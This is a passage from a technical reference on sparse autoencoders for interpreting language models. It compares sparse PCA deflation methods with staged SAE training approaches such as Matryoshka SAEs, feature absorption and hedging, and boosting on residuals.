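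It does this with knockoffs, artificial variables with the same correlations as the latents but no additional information about the label. A classifier trains on both, and each latent gets the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is its weight in the classifier and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its knockoff. A latent with no relation to the label is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of scores below $-t$ gives an estimate of the false discoveries above $t$. The method selects latents above the lowest threshold that satisfies

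$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations between all the latents would have required far more data, so he first kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512.

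The statistical guarantee requires knockoffs that match the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits the latents poorly because they are often exactly zero and never negative. He also reports results from only one random seed, although the knockoffs are random.

The test doesn't support his interpretation that about 75% of the examined latents are noise or spurious correlations. A latent that accurately detects French names could fail the test because such names have no relation to whether a review is positive, while a latent that mixes "excellent" with "film" could pass. The method can help select latents for a particular question, but it runs after training and doesn't set L0.

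### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it assumes | What it costs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder overlap, $c_{\text{dec}}$ | Features are close to perpendicular, and mixing affects many latents | One SAE per L0 value; no labels | Rules out low values; sometimes suggests a value |
| Description length | The shortest code uses the right features | Many SAEs of different widths with nearly equal error | A width and an L0, once someone sets the error |
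| Length matching (AFA) | Overlaps between active latents are small or cancel | One SAE, plus tuning of $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ | An L0 for each input, which depends on $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ |
| Sparse probing | The labelled tasks represent the intended use | One SAE per L0 value, plus labelled data | A value for those tasks on average |
| Monosemanticity with a limit on error | The score reflects interpretability | A search over λ for every $k$ | A value of λ, but not of $k$ |
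| Agreement between seeds | The correct dictionary is the only best solution | Several SAEs per L0 value | At most rules values out, mainly high ones |
| Knockoffs | Gaussian knockoffs resemble the latents | Labelled data and one classifier per SAE | A selection of latents; no L0 |

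## Successive components in ordinary and sparse PCA

Training an SAE produces all its directions together, whereas PCA can find its directions one at a time without changing earlier ones. PCA components generally lose the property that makes this possible when we require them to be sparse.

### Why extraction works in PCA

For data with $m$ variables, each shifted to have mean zero, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A component is a unit vector $u$, whose entries are called loadings. The score of an input $x$ is the dot product $u \cdot x$. The first component is the $u$ that maximizes the variance of the scores, $u^\top \Sigma u$.

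At the maximum, a tiny tilt of $u$ towards a perpendicular direction $w$ can't change the variance to first order. That change is proportional to $w^\top \Sigma u$, so $\Sigma u$ has no part perpendicular to $u$:

$$\Sigma u = \lambda u .$$

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the variance of the scores. For two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, the symmetry of $\Sigma$ gives

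$$\lambda_1\,(u_1 \cdot u_2) = u_2^\top \Sigma u_1 = \lambda_2\,(u_1 \cdot u_2),$$

which is possible only if $u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0$. So the loadings are orthogonal. The middle expression is the covariance of the two scores, so the scores are uncorrelated. Because the directions are perpendicular, their variances also add up: the first $r$ components explain $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r$, and all $m$ explain the total variance, which is the sum of the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

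To find the next component, we can remove the current one from the matrix and look for the largest variance again. This removal is called deflation. Hotelling's version subtracts $\lambda_1 u_1 u_1^\top$, which sets the first eigenvalue to zero and leaves every other eigenvector and eigenvalue alone. For example, the matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variances 3 and 1. Once we subtract the first, the second is the only direction with any variance left. For every $r$, the first $r$ components found this way explain as much variance as any $r$ directions can.

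### What sparsity breaks

An ordinary component usually mixes all the variables, which makes it hard to interpret. Sparse PCA therefore limits how many loadings can be non-zero. If we allow only one in our example, the candidates are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with variance 2. We choose $u = (1,0)$. Then $\Sigma u = (2,1)$, which isn't a multiple of $u$, so $u$ is not an eigenvector.

Many researchers kept using Hotelling's deflation anyway. Mackey (2008), in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, showed why this fails and compared it with alternatives. Applied to our $\Sigma$ and $u$, the three basic methods give:

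| Deflation | Formula | Matrix left | Does a removed direction stay removed in later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling | $\Sigma - (u^\top \Sigma u)\,uu^\top$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | No |
| Projection | $(I - uu^\top)\,\Sigma\,(I - uu^\top)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | Not always |
| Schur complement | $\Sigma - \dfrac{\Sigma uu^\top \Sigma}{u^\top \Sigma u}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | Yes |

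Hotelling's result can't be the covariance matrix of any data, because the first variable has variance 0 but covariance 1 with the second. The eigenvalues are about 2.41 and −0.41, so one direction has negative variance. If the next component may use both variables, it is the direction with variance 2.41, which includes the first variable again. The two components then appear to explain a variance of 4.41, although the total variance of the data is only 4.

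Projection deflation deletes everything along $u$ from the data. In this example, it deletes the first variable and leaves the second with its full variance of 2. Schur-complement deflation also removes whatever we can predict linearly from the first component's scores. The best linear prediction of the second variable is half the first variable, which accounts for 0.5 of the second's variance and leaves 1.5.

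Projection deflation can bring back a direction it removed earlier if the components aren't perpendicular. Mackey starts from two uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, and removes $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and then $(1,0)$. Those directions span the whole plane, so no variance should remain, but the second variable is left with variance 0.5. Removing only the part of each new direction that is perpendicular to the earlier ones prevents this. Schur-complement deflation doesn't need this correction, and *Multi-Rank Sparse and Functional PCA* (2019) likewise finds that it is the only one of the three methods that never reintroduces removed signal.

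Mackey also proposed generalised deflation, which chooses each component for the variance it explains beyond the previous ones. He tested the methods on the pit props data, a standard set of 13 measurements on 180 timber props, extracting six components with at most four non-zero loadings each. With the better of two search algorithms, these components explained 77.0% of the variance under Hotelling's deflation and 82.2% under generalised deflation. Six ordinary principal components explain 87%.

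### Orthogonal loadings or uncorrelated scores

The difference between 2 and 1.5 in the table comes from two ways of reconstructing data from a score. We can multiply the score by $u$, which reconstructs only the first variable and explains 2 of the total variance of 4. Or we can use the score to predict every variable by regression, which explains 2.5. Merola (2018), in *Projection Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, uses regression to define the variance explained by a component:

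$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma^2 u}{u^\top \Sigma u}.$$

For an eigenvector this is $\lambda$, so in ordinary PCA both reconstructions give the same answer. For sparse components the answers differ, and Merola criticises other sparse PCA methods for maximising the variance of the scores instead of the variance explained.

Neither figure can be added up across arbitrary components. Merola's formula gives 2.5 for each of our two variables on its own, and the sum of 5 exceeds the total variance of 4. He therefore counts only the extra variance that a new component explains once regression has removed the earlier ones. The second variable then adds 1.5, and the total is 4. *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (Liu, Niang and colleagues, 2020) adopts an alternative from Shen and Huang, which projects the data onto the space spanned by the loadings. It gives 2 for the first component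 and 4 for both. Merola's total is never lower than this one, because regression finds the best linear reconstruction from the scores. Percentages from papers that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

When we choose the second component, we can again keep the loadings orthogonal or the scores uncorrelated, but not both. The direction orthogonal to $(1,0)$ is $(0,1)$, which uses only one variable, but its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the first component's. The direction with uncorrelated scores is $(1,-2)/\sqrt{5}$, which uses both variables and has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with $(1,0)$.

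Liu and colleagues say that sparse PCA can't have both orthogonal loadings and uncorrelated scores. This is strictly true for a complete set of $m$ components, because orthogonal loadings that give uncorrelated scores must then be eigenvectors. A smaller set can happen to have both. For instance, if two variables are uncorrelated with each other, each can be a component on its own, even if both are correlated with a third variable.

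Hu, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation*, argue for orthogonal loadings because very sparse orthogonal components usually involve different variables, so each has its own meaning. Cheng and Hu (2026), in *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA*, add that non-orthogonal components can bring back multicollinearity, meaning correlated inputs in a later statistical model. But orthogonal loadings don't prevent this, as the correlation of 0.5 in our example shows. If the scores will be used in a regression, uncorrelated scores matter more than orthogonal loadings.

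### Enforcing orthogonality exactly

Projection deflation doesn't guarantee orthogonal loadings either. Without a sparsity limit, the best direction in the deflated matrix is automatically perpendicular to the one we removed. With a limit, the best perpendicular direction may need too many variables, and a sparse direction that is slightly off may score higher. Cheng and Hu's example matrix shows this:

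$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With at most two variables per component, one of the best first components is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, with variance 6. After projection deflation, the best second component is about $(0.996,\ 0,\ -0.094)$, with variance 5.04 in the deflated matrix. Its cosine similarity with the first is −0.04. The best second component exactly perpendicular to the first is $(1,0,0)$, with variance 5.

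Cheng and Hu's algorithm makes each component orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For each allowed set of variables, it finds the direction of greatest variance that meets this constraint, and it keeps the best of these directions. A faster version skips sets that can't improve the result by more than a chosen tolerance. Their experiments used only 20 variables from a colon cancer dataset, so they are better evidence that the method works than that it scales.

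Solving each step exactly doesn't make the whole set optimal. In the same example, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also has variance 6, so it is an equally good first component. Continuing from each one gives:

| First component | Variances of the three components | Total after two |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 6, 4, 2 | 10 |
| $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ | 6, 5, 1 | 11 |

The same problem can occur without ties. If we raise the first entry of $Q$ from 5 to 5.01, the first component in the top row becomes slightly better, so a method that works one component at a time must choose it. It ends up with about 10.01 after two components, when 11.01 was possible.

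### Computing the components together

The best set of $r$ sparse components may therefore not contain the best set of $r - 1$. Hu and colleagues use this to argue for computing all the components jointly.

Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2022), in *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components*, maximise the total variance of all the components together, while keeping them orthogonal and limiting the number of non-zero loadings. Finding the best loadings is NP-hard even when the variables in each component are already known. The paper develops three algorithms that find good orthogonal solutions and compute an upper bound on the total variance any solution could achieve. A solution's variance falls short of the best possible by at most its gap to this bound.

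They compared these algorithms with earlier ones on 11 datasets, extracting two or three components. In the table, the deflation method finds each sparse component by an exact search and then applies projection deflation. Orthogonality violation is 0 when the loadings are perpendicular.

| Total number of non-zero loadings allowed | Method | Share explained | Orthogonality violation |
|---|---|---|---|
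| Up to the number of variables | Best orthogonal algorithm | 0.151 | 0 |
| Up to the number of variables | Deflation | 0.152 | 0.012 |
| More than the number of variables | Best orthogonal algorithm | 0.519 | 0 |
| More than the number of variables | Deflation | 0.519 | 0.146 |

Requiring exact orthogonality barely reduced the explained variance here, and deflation's small lead may come from counting overlapping variance twice. Similarly, on the pit props data, with six components and 24 non-zero loadings in total, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet explained 81% of the variance with orthogonal components, close to the 82.2% that Mackey got without requiring orthogonality. However, these comparisons all used small numbers of components, always fewer than the number of variables.

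Cory-Wright and Pauphilet present their pit props result as achieving what Lu and Zhang thought impossible in 2012. The result doesn't settle that claim, because Lu and Zhang were looking for components that were both nearly orthogonal and uncorrelated, and Cory-Wright and Pauphilet don't require uncorrelated scores.

Another joint approach starts from ordinary PCA and rotates the result. Rotating the first $r$ principal components within the space they span leaves the total variance explained unchanged and keeps the loadings orthogonal. Chen and Rohe (2021), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, look for a rotation that makes most loadings small, then shrink the loadings and set the smallest to zero. In our two-variable example, rotating the eigenvectors by 45° gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which each use a single variable and together explain all the variance. The rotated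 scores are correlated, and the components have no natural order, so Chen and Rohe sort them by the variance of their scores. Shrinking the loadings and setting some to zero can also make them no longer orthogonal.

### A sparsity setting for each component

Extracting components one at a time also means choosing a sparsity level for each one. For eight components of a gene expression dataset, Mackey allowed 9, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 non-zero loadings in turn. Hu and colleagues warn that many methods produce dense leading components, which explain most of the variance, followed by sparse minor ones. The components can then look sparse on average even though the important ones are as hard to interpret as before.

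As with SAEs, there is no accepted rule for choosing these settings. Liu and colleagues tried three criteria with a variant of sparse PCA designed for counts, using a small table of how often people matched 10 colours with 9 pieces of music. BIC, which weighs fit against the number of non-zero weights, kept 6 colours and 2 pieces in the first component, and 2 colours and 1 piece in the second. Liu and colleagues judged the second result too sparse. An index based on fit and the share of zeros kept 6 colours and 3 pieces in the first component, and 6 colours and 4 pieces in the second. Cross-validation, which hides some entries and tests how well the method predicts them, gave settings from 0.33 to 0.75 in ten repeats, out of a possible range of only about 0.33 to 1.

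Giving every component the same limit on non-zero loadings may be good enough. Cory-Wright and Pauphilet tried every way of dividing 15 or 30 non-zero loadings among three components on four datasets. The best division explained on average only 1.75% more variance than an equal division, and at most 6.3% more.

Merola replaces the separate limits with a single required share $\alpha$. His method computes the next ordinary component of the deflated data and adds variables until they predict at least a share $\alpha$ of that component's variance, so the number of variables can differ between components. In our example, the first variable alone predicts 75% of the variance of the first principal component, which is enough at $\alpha = 0.75$ but not at 0.8. The user still has to choose $\alpha$, but unlike an SAE's λ, its meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the data.

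### Where the comparison with SAEs stops

If we stack the inputs as rows of a matrix $X$, both PCA and an SAE approximate it, apart from any offset, as

$$X \approx A D^\top ,$$

where each column of $D$ is a direction and each row of $A$ holds the coefficients for one input. Sparse PCA puts the zeros in $D$, so each direction involves only a few variables, but an input generally has a non-zero score on every component. An SAE puts the zeros in $A$, so each input uses only a few directions, but each direction can involve every neuron.

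Sparse loadings help when the individual variables are meaningful, such as genes or measurements of a timber prop. They would be less useful for a language model, whose neurons are often polysemantic. The sparse singular value decomposition that Liu and colleagues describe is closer to an SAE because it can penalize the scores instead. However, that penalty limits how many inputs each component is active on, whereas TopK limits how many latents are active on each input.

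As in sparse PCA, when SAE directions aren't perpendicular, the amount a latent explains depends on which others we have already counted. Subtracting one latent's contribution before choosing the next raises the same questions about order and double counting.

Deflation is harder to apply to SAEs because it removes a direction from every input. After we remove $m$ independent directions from $m$-dimensional data, nothing is left, so neither PCA nor Schur-complement deflation can produce a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. In the example from the start of this reference, removing $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1)$ from all the data would leave nothing to learn $d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ from. An SAE latent contributes only to the inputs on which it is active. If we subtract only those contributions, the other inputs still contain variation along its direction, so training on the residuals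 can continue beyond $m$ directions.

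## Learning the dictionary in stages

Unlike PCA components, SAE latents have no inherent order. If we swap two latents, together with their encoder weights, thresholds and decoder directions, the reconstruction, L0 and loss stay the same. An SAE with $n$ latents therefore has $n!$ equally good numberings.

To learn features in order, we have to add stages to the training. Researchers have trained SAEs of increasing width, trained nested dictionaries together, and trained new SAEs on what earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

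### What a wider dictionary adds

The simplest approach is to train a small SAE and then train a larger one from scratch, both with the ordinary loss. The larger SAE doesn't have to keep any of the smaller one's latents, and it may have several latents where the smaller one had one, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) in a small SAE and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

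*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether larger SAEs add new features or recombine old ones. Its method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The squared error falls if the latent carries new information and rises if it repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, because the reconstruction then includes that content twice.

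"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight SAEs on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, to test adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller SAE. Adding latents below 0.7, called novel, tended to reduce the smaller SAE's reconstruction error. Latents above 0.7 were mostly useful only when they replaced their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

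When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the latents had no close match in the smaller SAE. One responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error averaged 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose on those inputs, but by half as much.

The other 879 latents outnumber the 768 in the original dictionary, so more than half of the larger dictionary represents information the original already captured. Some of these latents resemble several old ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. This lowers L0 but increases the overlap between latents.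 If the colours and shapes are perpendicular and equally strong, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

The 0.7 threshold can miss such combinations. An equal mixture of three perpendicular old directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it adds nothing. The 657 may include some of these mixtures.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and reconstructs each direction from an average of four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random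 ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction in this space, so the latents share structure. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

This is good evidence that wide SAEs reuse the same parts, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are the basic parts. A meta-SAE has its own width and L0, and it leaves 45% of the variance unexplained.

Widening the dictionary improves the fit, but the larger dictionary doesn't build on the smaller one as a first stage. From the narrowest to the widest GPT-2 SAE, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

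### Absorption

A general latent can remain in a wider SAE but become less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 0, the parent, is present on 25% of inputs. Feature 1, the child, is present on 5%, and only when the parent is. The SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. With the hierarchy, it learned one latent for the parent alone and another for the sum of parent and child. Here is what that saves:

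| | Separate latents | Latent for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents when both features are present | 2 | 1 |
| L1 when both features are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L0 for the two features | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity of the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The parent latent has to turn off when the child is present. Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the input with $f_0 - f_1$, which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 when both are present. Its decoder direction is still exactly $f_0$, so the latent looks correct even though it misses the fifth of the parent's occurrences that the child's latent has absorbed.

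Chanin and colleagues found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE. The main "starts with S" latent is active on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short", which has its own latent. This latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear classifier found, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other words that start with "S", so the two contribute a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent had a large effect on the language model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

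Absorption can therefore leave a much lower similarity between decoder directions than the 0.71 in the toy model. If the parent and child directions are perpendicular, a similarity of 0.12 requires a child about eight times as strong as the parent. A search for similar decoder directions could easily miss such a pair.

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common at larger widths and lower L0. The rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates.

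### Nested training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage absorption by making the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the input by itself. They choose several sizes $\mathcal{M}$, from a small prefix of the dictionary up to the whole of it, and add up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

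A further term in the loss revives inactive latents. Latents in the smallest prefix contribute to every error in the sum, while those at the end contribute only to the last error. General features are useful on more inputs, so they tend to end up at the front.

Suppose the smallest prefix contains the parent latent from the toy model but not the child latent. When both features are present and the parent latent is active, only the child feature is unexplained within that prefix, so the squared error is 1. If the parent latent is off, the error is 2. Absorption still saves an active latent, but it now increases the prefix's reconstruction error.

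This training keeps updating all the latents, so errors at every dictionary size continue to change the early ones. It also orders the latents only partially. With five fixed sizes, swapping two latents between groups changes the loss, but swapping them within a group doesn't. In another version, Bussmann and colleagues draw new sizes at random for every batch, which can order the latents more finely.

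As in sparse PCA, the best small dictionary may not be part of the best large one, so minimizing the sum of their errors means compromising between the two.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the cost in fit was small:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

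The Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK in sparse probing at every L0 tested, and they beat all six alternative designs at low L0. At higher L0, substituting their reconstructions into the language model harmed its predictions no more than substituting those of the other designs, despite the worse fit. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was clearly lower than in the other designs. Nested training thus reduces overlap between latents without requiring them to be orthogonal. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

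Some of this evidence concerns the problem that nested training is meant to solve. The absorption rate and the count of latents both come from first-letter tasks, where a general feature and many specific words form an obvious hierarchy. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where the features were independent, the Matryoshka SAE recovered almost none of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

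*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the hierarchy into the network instead. A small top-level SAE represents general concepts, and separate small SAEs represent refinements of them. Only a few of the separate SAEs run on each input, which saves computation. The designer fixes the levels in advance, whereas the levels of a Matryoshka SAE emerge from the loss.

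### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

The early part of a Matryoshka SAE has to work as a narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an SAE with too few latents wrongly mixes features it can't represent into the latents it has.

We can see this by giving the parent and child only one latent. The parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Let the latent's direction make an angle $\theta$ with the parent, leaning towards the child, and let its value be the projection of the input. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ for the parent alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ for both, so the expected error is

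$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$, the correct direction for the parent, this is 0.050. It falls to a minimum of 0.038 at about 13°. The best latent therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child. PCA would choose the same direction first if it didn't subtract the mean. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with these probabilities, and it also learned a child component about a quarter as large as the parent component.

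A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. The child never occurs without the parent, so including some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent active on more inputs. When the child could sometimes occur alone, a strong enough penalty did prevent mixing. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent learned a negative component of the other feature, and the penalty again made no difference. When they were independent, the latent didn't mix them, and the decoder bias took on the average strength of the missing feature. This fits the earlier explanation of why mixing at low L0 can disappear when features are uncorrelated.

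Hedging and absorption respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | The sparsity penalty or limit | The squared error |
| Gets worse with | A wider dictionary | A narrower dictionary |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | The encoder changes but the decoder stays correct | Both take on part of the other feature |

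To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the added latents. If an old latent had contained part of a new latent's feature, it should lose that part once the new latent represents the feature. In one case, the new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most to it was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which is often used in links to style sheets.

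The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. The exact amounts are less certain because the correction for noise may be incomplete. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the change along random directions, but activations vary more in some directions than others, so unrelated changes could also line up better with learned directions than with random ones.

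The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe. Chanin and colleagues therefore give each error in the Matryoshka sum its own weight, $\beta_m$. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. Absorption affected the parent latent when the inner weight was 0, and hedging dominated when only the inner error could train that latent.

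On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five dictionary sizes, from 128 to 32,768, and made each size's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger size's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than an ordinary SAE or an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing and feature splitting. Scores for isolating concepts were best at 0.75 on one measure and at higher values on a similar one. They don't expect one set of weights to balance every pair of features. The weights also add settings to choose, and they relied largely on labelled benchmarks to choose them.

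### Training a new SAE on the residual

We can also finish one stage before starting the next. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, use a procedure called boosting. They train an SAE $g_1$ on the activations, freeze it, train $g_2$ on the residual, and continue:

$$r^{(1)} = x, \qquad r^{(j+1)} = r^{(j)} - g_j\big(r^{(j)}\big)$$

Each SAE minimises the ordinary loss on its own residual. The final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs, which is the same as using one dictionary that contains all their directions. The total L0 is the sum of the L0s at each stage. Unlike with deflation, the combined dictionary can have more directions than the activation has dimensions.

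Gadgil and colleagues tested two kinds of SAE ensemble on three language models, one built by boosting and the other by averaging SAEs trained from different starting weights. They report that these ensembles reconstruct activations better than a single SAE with the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity. Training in stages therefore doesn't necessarily make reconstruction worse.

Training in stages can still lock in early mistakes. Suppose we freeze the single latent from the hedging example, which leans 13° from the parent towards the child. The residuals then all lie along the perpendicular direction, so a new latent there has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the child and −0.23 with the parent. The two latents are exactly orthogonal, but neither matches a feature. When only the parent is present, the correction needed along the new direction is negative, but a latent's activation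 can't be negative. Two stages of one latent each therefore leave an expected error of about 0.011, whereas two latents trained together can reach zero. If the first latent had matched the parent exactly, the residual would have contained only the child, and the second stage would have recovered it exactly.

Freezing old latents protects them from absorption, because the parent latent's encoder can't learn to turn off when the child feature is present. But it also makes any hedging in those latents permanent.

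In larger SAEs, training on residuals doesn't guarantee orthogonality either. The residual is perpendicular to the active directions only if the latents have the values that minimise the squared error. For the activation $(3, 4)$ and one active latent along $(0, 1)$, the value 4 leaves the residual $(3, 0)$. If shrinkage lowers the value to 3.5, the residual is $(3, 0.5)$, and a later SAE may learn the same direction again to supply the missing part. Even with the optimal values, the residual is perpendicular only to the latents active on that input, so directions learned in the next stage can still overlap with those of the inactive latents.

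#### Adding a specialised domain

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, use a single residual stage to adapt an SAE to specialised text. They train a second SAE, with 1,024 latents, to take the original activation as input and predict the first SAE's error. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with an average of 50 active latents in the first SAE and 5 in the second during training, adding the second SAE raised the variance explained from 57% to 72% on chemistry text and from 46% to 73% on Russian text. On general text, the variance explained changed by less than 1%.

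They compared several ways of adapting the SAE to United Nations debates:

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.719 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.719 | 0.774 | 61 |
| New latents in the old SAE, old ones frozen | 0.716 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Retraining the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 50 |

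Retraining everything gave by far the best fit on the debates but ruined it on general text. The two methods that froze the old latents came out nearly level, which makes sense. If the old reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is fixed and the new latents add $\hat{e}$, the remaining error is

$$x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e}) = (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e},$$

so reconstructing the activation and reconstructing the old SAE's error are the same task. The methods differ in how they allocate active latents and in other details of training. The latents of the separate SAE overlapped less with the old dictionary and needed a slightly lower L0, but most of the benefit seems to come from freezing the old latents.

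*ReSAE* (2026) applies staged learning across layers. It fits a linear map from an earlier layer's activation to a later one's, subtracts the prediction, and trains the later layer's SAE on the remainder. This resembles Schur-complement deflation, and it removes the linearly predictable part even if no SAE latent represented it. The aim is for each SAE to encode only what is new at its layer.

### What the residual contains

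If the residual consisted of features the SAE hadn't yet learned, more stages would eventually find them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether it does by predicting the residual from the activation with a linear map. If an SAE misses a feature that barely overlaps with the others, that feature's contribution to the residual is close to a linear function of the activation, so a linear map should recover it.

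Across SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance. It explained less for wider SAEs, as we would expect if they miss fewer features. But as width increased at a fixed L0, the part it couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues conclude that this nonlinear part probably contains fewer unlearned features, and that larger SAEs may never remove it.

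They then trained a new SAE on each part of the residual from a Gemma 2 9B SAE. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences support the distinction, but they are small. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, so that part has some structure, though it may not consist of features the language model uses.

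Features can also stay in the residual because learning them wouldn't improve the SAE's loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which an optimal dictionary can leave a feature out. Roughly, the feature must vary widely while each latent is off, and no latent can be too similar to it. SAEs trained on web text violated these conditions when tested on code. That may help explain the large gains on chemistry and Russian text, where the first SAE's dictionary was no longer close to optimal. On text like the first SAE's training data, a second SAE with the same sparsity setting has less to gain from such features, but it can still improve the fit just by allowing more latents to be active.

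## Selecting latents one at a time for each input

Residuals can also guide the encoding of a single input with a fixed dictionary. An ordinary SAE encoder scores all latents against the same activation in one pass, so no score depends on which other latents the encoder selects. Pursuit algorithms instead choose one latent, subtract its contribution from the activation, and score every latent again against the residual.

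### Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit

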